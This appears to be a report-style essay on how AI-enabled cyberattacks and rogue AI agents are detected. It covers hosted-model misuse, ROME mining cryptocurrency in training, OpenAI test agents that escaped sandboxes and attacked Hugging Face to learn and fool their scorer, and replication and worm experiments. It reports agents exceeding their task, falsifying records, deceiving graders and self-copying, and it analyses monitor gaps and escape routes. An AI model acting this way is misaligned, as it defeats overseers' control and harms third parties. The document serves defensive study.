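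The objection is right about numbers, but it is less convincing if it means that only beginners get caught. The DFIR Report called its operator's campaign "disciplined and long-running", and he had built a reliable system for finding victims and sorting them by value, yet he still left the server open. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who ran 66 operations against governments and companies in sixteen days and reached 48 systems, all from one exposed server. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that in July three open directories held the logs of an agent that had been exploring the ministry's network. These were serious targets, and as far as anyone can tell, the people who chose them were not beginners.

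Intruders who hide their internet addresses can still leave other evidence. McCarthy and Ramati followed a campaign in which almost every request came from a different address, with more than 220 used against a single target, so blocking addresses was almost useless. But the agents put words such as "pentest" in the names of things they created, and they numbered their tasks in a sequence that continued from one victim to the next. Wiz used these and other clues to link the campaign to attacks on more than a dozen organisations, with varying confidence.

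Wiz did not say who was behind the campaign. The agents' habits had exposed it, but the changing addresses had helped protect the person running it. Investigators had no copy of the operator's files, so they had nothing like the CV or the Telegram chat. A moderately careful user of these tools may well be noticed without being identified.

An operator's chance of having left evidence exposed grows with time, and it grows much faster for careless operators than for careful ones. To use invented rates, an operator with a 5% chance each month of leaving something open for researchers to find has about a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), while one with a 0.5% monthly chance has about a 6% chance. The known cases could therefore include most of the careless operators who stay active for long and hardly any of the careful ones.

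The balance could also shift because much of the carelessness is easy to fix. If ARTEX's developer had shipped the program with its control page closed, thousands of users would have been harder to find without having to learn anything about security. Some of the tools already automate parts of the hiding. The security company ReversingLabs analyzed 184 versions of ARTEX and its offshoots and found agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. Working notes will be harder to eliminate, because an agent on a long job needs some record of what it has done.

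## Misuse of hosted models: what the provider can see and stop

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and closed the group's accounts over the next ten days. Because Claude is a hosted model, the group's instructions had passed through Anthropic's systems from the start, so detecting the campaign didn't depend on finding a folder left open to the internet, as it did for researchers with some of the intruders of 2026.

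### The 2025 espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude Code did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. Claude also overstated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

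Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress under oath in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system raised an alarm, and people began investigating. Over the next ten days they closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also shared technical details with partners, including other AI companies. The last of these accounts therefore closed no more than about 24 days after the first confirmed attack.

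The usage logs also helped Anthropic work out who was responsible, because they showed when the group worked even though it had hidden where it was connecting from. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Graham added that the hackers observed Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours alone are weak evidence, but the targets and network infrastructure also resembled those of earlier Chinese operations.

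Closing the accounts ended the group's known use of Claude but not its access to its victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed some of that access to other teams, who may not have needed Claude to keep using it. In the terms used for the earlier cases, Anthropic exposed and interrupted the campaign, but the victims still had to remove the intruders.

### An account that outsiders could not check

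Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in.

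The public therefore must largely take Anthropic's word, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. Graham's sworn testimony added detail but came from the same company. A later case makes the account more believable. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) compares GTG-1002 with the Mexican government breach a few months later, for which an outside company, Gambit Security, recovered the attacker's records. In those records, a single operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. This is good evidence that such an operation is possible, though it doesn't show who was behind the 2025 campaign.

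Anthropic has since given outsiders more to check. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes technical indicators for many of its cases. Some findings also overlap with other people's work. For instance, Microsoft had already described the method a Russian espionage operation used against guests on hotel Wi-Fi.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only the subset of banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the number does not measure how common such misuse is.

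Of these accounts, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The provider may see malware as its maker writes it, whereas a victim's security team usually has nothing to detect until the attack reaches its network.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rating adds scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The ODNI's formula multiplies its factors, but Guru and colleagues chose addition because a single zero would make the product zero, and they wanted working malware to count even if it had no known victim yet. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk ratings, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled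 users asking for help with live operations.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts had used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that connected one step of an attack to the next. Someone who examined its requests one at a time, or just counted techniques, could have missed this.

### How long the operations lasted

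The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rarely states how long Anthropic took to notice them, but it gives a period of use for several cases. The last column below is partly inferred.

| Operation | Reported period | Activity in that time | What the bans could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Up to about 24 days after the first confirmed attack | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Access to victims that other teams may have held |
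| French-speaking hacktivist | A month | 42 targets, internal access to at least 14 | Theft of political and personal data |
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Attacks on several organisations | Theft of the victims' data |
| Bird flu researcher in a country where Claude is unavailable | Several weeks | Thousands of messages with Anthropic's weaker models | The research plans |
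| Freelance drone developers in Russia | Mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Software for an autonomous attack swarm | Code saved on their own machines |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba, using Claude to train Alibaba's models | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges | Training data they had already collected |

These periods are short by the standards of a criminal investigation. The FBI had known about Kalinkin, the alleged DanaBot salesman, for more than three years before it seized the malware's servers.

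Closing an account after two weeks can stop a long espionage campaign, but it comes too late to prevent thefts that finish within a day or two. In one intrusion, ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, the thieves took more than 2,100 sets of tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

A provider can block a request faster than it can investigate an account. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block requests for prohibited work, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Security professionals can apply for access to some of the riskier functions, because they often need to do the same things as attackers.

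### What the provider learns

Anyone who uses a hosted model has to send the provider every instruction in a form the model can read. EncroChat's customers lost their secrecy when police broke into their supplier, whereas a model provider may look for misuse itself and can cut off customers when it finds any.

No team of people could read all this traffic, so Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that flag suspicious text, and has investigators follow up. The investigators can also look for other accounts with the same habits or infrastructure. In one influence operation, they linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account through shared hosting.

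Operators also volunteer facts that a network log would not contain. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. A weapons team in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. To get that help, the team had to describe the test, which left Claude's American provider with a record of the failure.

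Check Point Research found that every AI-enabled operation in its spring 2026 review was discovered through an attacker's mistake or a provider's monitoring, and none by the victims' own security systems. The review covers only a few cases, but it suggests that the provider is sometimes the only party able to notice an operation.

Providers sometimes need an outside tip to find misuse in conversations they already have. That was how Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, after a tip from OpenAI.

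A provider can also see a request without recognising its purpose. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the other person believed they were talking to a human. In two cases involving toxins and venoms, Anthropic's biology safeguards let most of the work through by design, because similar research can produce medicines. Other cases were plain failures, such as one of three linked Chinese operations to monitor dissidents and petitioners, in which Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

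### New accounts and stolen keys

A banned user can open another account. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the platform's operator returned within days. Alibaba's operators lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

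Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity, as banks do in KYC checks, and it bans those who fail. This is less useful against resellers, because the provider may not know who is behind each request from a reseller's account. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. But customers who share a reseller can also lose access together, which is another case of correlated failure. Some of Alibaba's accounts had carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning those accounts could disrupt three companies at once.

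Other users steal their access. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a customer's account. A thief who has one pays nothing and, like the user of a stolen agent, appears under the customer's name. The hacktivist in the table ran his whole campaign on stolen keys. Check Point Research reports that criminals now harvest such keys on a large scale, so a thief whose key is cancelled may just switch to another. In the cases Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's own.

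A stolen API key can help hide who is making a request, but the provider still receives the instructions. Investigators who recognise the activity can cancel the key and warn its owner, even if they never identify the thief.

### Leaving for another model

Some users who ran into Anthropic's safeguards switched to other models. The virology platform's developer began using more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. They gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. When a user switches to another hosted model, its provider can still see the requests, which is one reason Anthropic shares its findings with competitors.

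Check Point Research found users of criminal forums recommending privately run open-weight models as a way to avoid monitoring. It also reports that more advanced criminals use open or uncensored models when commercial ones restrict what they can do. But forum advice is weak evidence of what people do, and no provider can count the users who have switched to running models on their own machines.

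An operator who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one gives up some capability, since the best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build a private system. She suspected they used Claude because they wanted to be seen. Graham thought they probably chose Claude for its skill at coding and working as an agent. If he is right, they accepted a higher risk of exposure in return for a better tool.

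Some operators need the hosted model only while they build something. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to develop a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran AI models on local computers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account disrupted further development but did not affect the system already in use.

A rogue AI agent that still runs on its developer's computers is as exposed as these operators were, if somebody monitors it. The developer loses that advantage if the agent copies its weights elsewhere. However, an escaped copy that relied on a larger hosted model for difficult work would be exposed to that model's provider.

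## ROME and the Hugging Face attack: AI agents that acted without orders

A company that trains or tests an AI agent on its own computers can record every command the agent runs, so it ought to be the first to notice when the agent goes beyond its task. ROME's developers learned from a firewall that their agent had been mining cryptocurrency during training. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

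### ROME

ROME is an open-source model for writing software and other tasks that involve running commands. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. Each attempt was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access.

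Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the model had started these actions itself.

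ROME diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a method that can let an outsider get past a firewall. The prompts contained no instruction to do either, and the tasks did not require it. The developers describe both actions as side effects of reinforcement learning.

The evidence doesn't establish that this was an early attempt at independence. In their account of the episode, the developers mention no wallet for the mined coins and do not say who, if anyone, was at the other end of the connection. People who hijack servers often use them for mining, and a model could have learned this from text about such cases.

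ROME seems to have done nothing to hide. It mined cryptocurrency on its developers' processors, behind a firewall that reported to them, while their software logged its commands. The developers still needed some time to find the cause, because they were looking for a human intruder or a faulty setting.

### A message board on a package server

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was also running agents in sandboxes, many without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages from an internal server that stored copies of them. They shared one login to the server, so an agent could leave something there for others to find.

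OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the first note to 12 May, when an agent in training left it on the server to ask for a file that it needed but its task had not supplied: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the notes.

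In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the server while working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

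The next day the agents found another way to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The three researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety lab Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed others using the same server and posted a request for help. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

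OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Agents with the hardest tasks were the most likely to look for help. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Erasing the first board stopped the agents' conversation for only a few days. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This model was in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks training reinforced its habit of improvising channels like it. Wiping the server deleted the messages but left that habit in the model's weights.

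### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents hoped to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

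The two motives overlapped. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven of the attackers showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The agents also wrongly thought that OpenAI was using a scorer that read transcripts. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

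Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the agents' exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

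### The attack

On 9 July, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its files, including credentials for internal systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

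More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, but the damage to Hugging Face's customers was comparatively small. According to the company's own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

The attack was already weakening before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, since the agents had not discussed running out of time. The failure was correlated because hundreds of attackers were relying on the same company's computers. The agents still running had found little that would help them fool the scorer. On 13 July Hugging Face locked them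 out and contacted Modal about the base.

### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | Let the test continue |
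| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An overloaded server with an unauthorised administrator account | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its production systems | Locked the intruder out |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual requests for access inside its research systems | Began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Connected the two incidents |

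Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the June alert came two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The staff who handled it correctly identified both the test and the message board. After the July outage, OpenAI treated the matter mainly as a flaw in the package server and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of agents communicating with one another.

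Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security signals flagged the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. It did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on, but suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one.

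Hugging Face's investigators needed an AI to read more than 17,000 recorded events. When they submitted the attacker's commands to hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, just as such safeguards obstruct attackers who use them. The investigators used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents running on a different unreleased model, which were spreading through OpenAI's research systems. These agents had found keys that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and had used them to regain administrator access.

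While investigating this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed the connection.

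OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they described a crime against another company, while Hugging Face knew about the crime but had no suspect. The server name might have pointed to OpenAI sooner. But intruders often work through other people's machines, as these agents did through Modal's customer, so an investigator could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim.

Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. They at least had a known company to question, and OpenAI could search its records, admit responsibility and switch the agents off. It shut down the research model's known workloads by 23 July and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running on its own computers. A copy on a stranger's computer would presumably take longer to find.

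### What better monitoring would have caught

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In this system, an AI examines an agent's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The agents had written openly about cheating, so such a monitor would have had plenty to find. Before July, OpenAI had used similar monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research tests.

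The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert also has to lead somebody to act. On 27 June the alert worked and the staff identified the source, but the test continued. OpenAI has also changed its response procedure, and responders are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. It had turned those safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. This is a reasonable way to test a dangerous ability, but it meant that OpenAI monitored some of its models most capable of hacking less closely than it monitored customers' use of its products.

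Anthropic also missed three intrusions by its own models, finding them only when it went back over more than 141,000 test runs. At roughly one intrusion per 47,000 runs, a team of people reading samples would be unlikely to find any. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a thousand would produce about 141 false alarms along with the three real ones, and someone would have to check each of them.

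In September 2026, Reuters reported that AI agents had used a public wiki as a message board. A developer that monitors only its own servers could miss messages on an outside website. But wikis usually keep a public history of every edit, so outsiders may find the agents' messages more easily there than on a company's internal server.

### What the agents protected

The agents did take some precautions. The security company HiddenLayer found two public storage areas on Hugging Face's site where the agents had left tools and stolen files. Its report, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), says that they consistently encrypted the secrets they stole and the results of their scouting. They also gave some malicious uploads harmless-looking descriptions and tried to get around automated checks that blocked their next step.

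The agents also guarded against impersonation by one another. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that two messages came from the same author. The signatures made messages harder to forge but did not keep them secret. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

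Agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

The agents' stated reason for this was always to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. But they could read only a fraction of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search them. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. The searches could also have missed an agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

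### What they left open

HiddenLayer obtained 510 of the 544 files listed in the two storage areas without breaking into anything. The files covered eight and a half hours of the attack and included the agents' tools, stolen data and working credentials. One database credential had no expiry date. Anyone who found the storage areas at the time could have used the credentials to follow the agents into Hugging Face's systems.

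The agents encrypted what they stole but usually left their status reports readable, and HiddenLayer learned most of the names of the systems involved from those reports. HiddenLayer could not read many of the encrypted files. Hugging Face deciphered most of what the agents had encrypted, using some of their logs, which it had recovered from the base on Modal, and help from GLM-5.2. The logs also let Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. As with EncroChat, encryption was little help once investigators had reached a machine where the agents worked.

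The agents' activity was conspicuous. They scanned OpenAI's network, crashed its package server and repeated one another's work. In one case they ran the same attack on six copies of a program within six minutes and got identical results. They averaged almost three recorded actions a minute, whereas human intruders who want to stay in a network often wait between steps so that defenders won't notice a pattern.

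The agents also seem to have thought little about what would happen if someone discovered them. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

All this would be reckless for a system trying to survive on its own, but these agents were trying to pass a test. They ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, and an agent's work ended when it submitted an answer. They had no reason to keep their access to Hugging Face once they had learned how the scorer worked. Their carelessness is therefore weak evidence that an escaped AI would be careless.

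If anything, the agents concealed their behavior where they thought it mattered. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and dozens of them worked on ways to deceive it. They had no comparable reason to worry about a security engineer at Hugging Face. An agent that expected people to shut it down might put the same effort into hiding from those people.

The agents that joined the board on 8 July found it by accident, because any agent that looked through the server could read its messages. A board that OpenAI's staff could not read would also have been much harder for new agents to discover, and the attack on Hugging Face might never have reached 700 participants.

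## Replication tests: can models obtain computers and money unaided?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI paid for. An AI that had left its developer would have to obtain its own computers, and several groups have tested whether models can do this. In laboratories, AI agents can now break into a badly protected machine, install a working copy of a model there and keep operating from that copy. There is much less evidence on whether models can obtain money, because researchers usually supplied the machines. Hardly anyone has tested whether a copy survives once somebody starts looking for it.

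### From separate skills to a complete copy

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights away from the developer, installing them on new computers and keeping them running there. Agents could already rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to set up copies that would last.

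The best model in the tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would meet this standard (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). Failed attempts do little harm if nobody is watching. But for an AI that has to stay unnoticed, nine failures might do more harm than one success does good, because a company that rejects a false identity document can keep a record of it.

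RepliBench scored each skill separately, but in May 2026 the research group Palisade tested hacking and copying together. Its researchers put an agent in one isolated environment and a weak web application in another, told the agent where the target was, and instructed it to break in and install a copy of a model. A run succeeded if the copied model answered a request.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
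|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, smaller) | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Breaking in was easier than copying. Opus 4 took control every time but almost never got a copy running, and most of the improvement over the next nine months was in copying. The Claude models worked alone while the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent, so comparisons between the two families are rough.

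The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it left a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Refusals offer little protection, since anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude runs on its provider's computers and could not reach its own weights, so the researchers gave it Qwen's weights to install. A hosted model that did this in the real world would spread a different and probably weaker model.

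Palisade also let copies spread from one machine to the next. On four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B broke into the second machine and installed itself there. The new copy attacked the third machine, and the copy there attacked the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. If each of the three steps had the 33% success rate of the single tests, only about 4% of such chains would finish without a retry, so the run shows that a chain is possible but is weak evidence that one is likely.

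O'Reilly, an outside expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that the researchers had planted the weaknesses. He said malware had been copying itself for decades, but he knew of nobody who had done it in the wild with a locally run language model.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

Traditional worms such as WannaCry carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops them. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) described a worm that works out how to attack each machine it meets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. They released the worm in a simulated company network of 33 machines, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

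On average, the worm took over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The paper gives the share taken over as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had identified. In some runs, the copying reached a seventh generation. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

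Few machines at an ordinary company can run a language model, so the worm divided the work. Machines with a graphics processor ran the model, and the others sent prompts to them. Copies also shared stolen passwords and reserved targets so that no two would attack the same one. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm has no central point whose removal would stop it. But coordinating the copies creates regular traffic between infected machines, which a defender could notice. Machines without a graphics processor also can't carry out further attacks if the defender finds and shuts down all the machines that run the model for them.

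Much of the worm's ability came from the software the researchers built around the model. This software broke each attack into stages, kept notes, and guided the model in exploiting the weaknesses it found. The researchers argue that small models reason well enough for this work but lack technical knowledge, which the software provided. An escaped model would have to bring such software with it or write its own.

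### Television boxes and a separate server

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied much cheaper hardware. They estimated that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens. Such an AI would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, though the number of infected devices might take days to double.

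In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for a single box to hold the model.

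Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a million a month. Many of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had transcripts of millions of tokens, though these included text the agents had only read. A model this slow might still manage a simple routine of scanning and copying, but it would react slowly to a defender.

The copying test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one and told it to spread. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Much smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

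The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that the researchers acknowledged. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound for real devices. The imitation devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the worm. The television boxes ran a model but did not copy it anywhere, while the imitation devices received copies but did not run the directing model. Anthropic has therefore not yet shown a worm that both spreads between devices and runs its directing model on them.

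The "months away" warning depends on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman calculated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They called this a rough estimate.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that Anthropic's own software had started the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines were left open. The open machines are a serious limitation. The instruction to spread matters less if the worry is about criminals, since a criminal releasing such a worm would give it the same instruction.

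The small models got better at setting up a model when each copy could read notes left by earlier copies. According to Nolan, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. These notes would be as useful to an investigator as the working files that exposed several of the intruders of 2026.

### What the researchers supplied

| | Palisade, May 2026 | Toronto, June 2026 | Anthropic copying test, October 2026 |
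|---|---|---|---|
| Where the targets came from | Researchers named each target | Worm searched a network of 33 machines | Worm searched a network of eight machines |
| How well protected they were | One simple weakness each, no other defences | At least one weakness each, no active defence | An open connection with no login |
| Where the controlling model ran | Qwen on the machine it attacked from, Claude on its provider's computers | On infected machines, after a start on outside ones | On a separate server |
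| Who provided accounts and money | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

Palisade's researchers thought the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding suitable servers. A suitable server has to be reachable from the internet, insecure enough to break into, and powerful enough to run the model.

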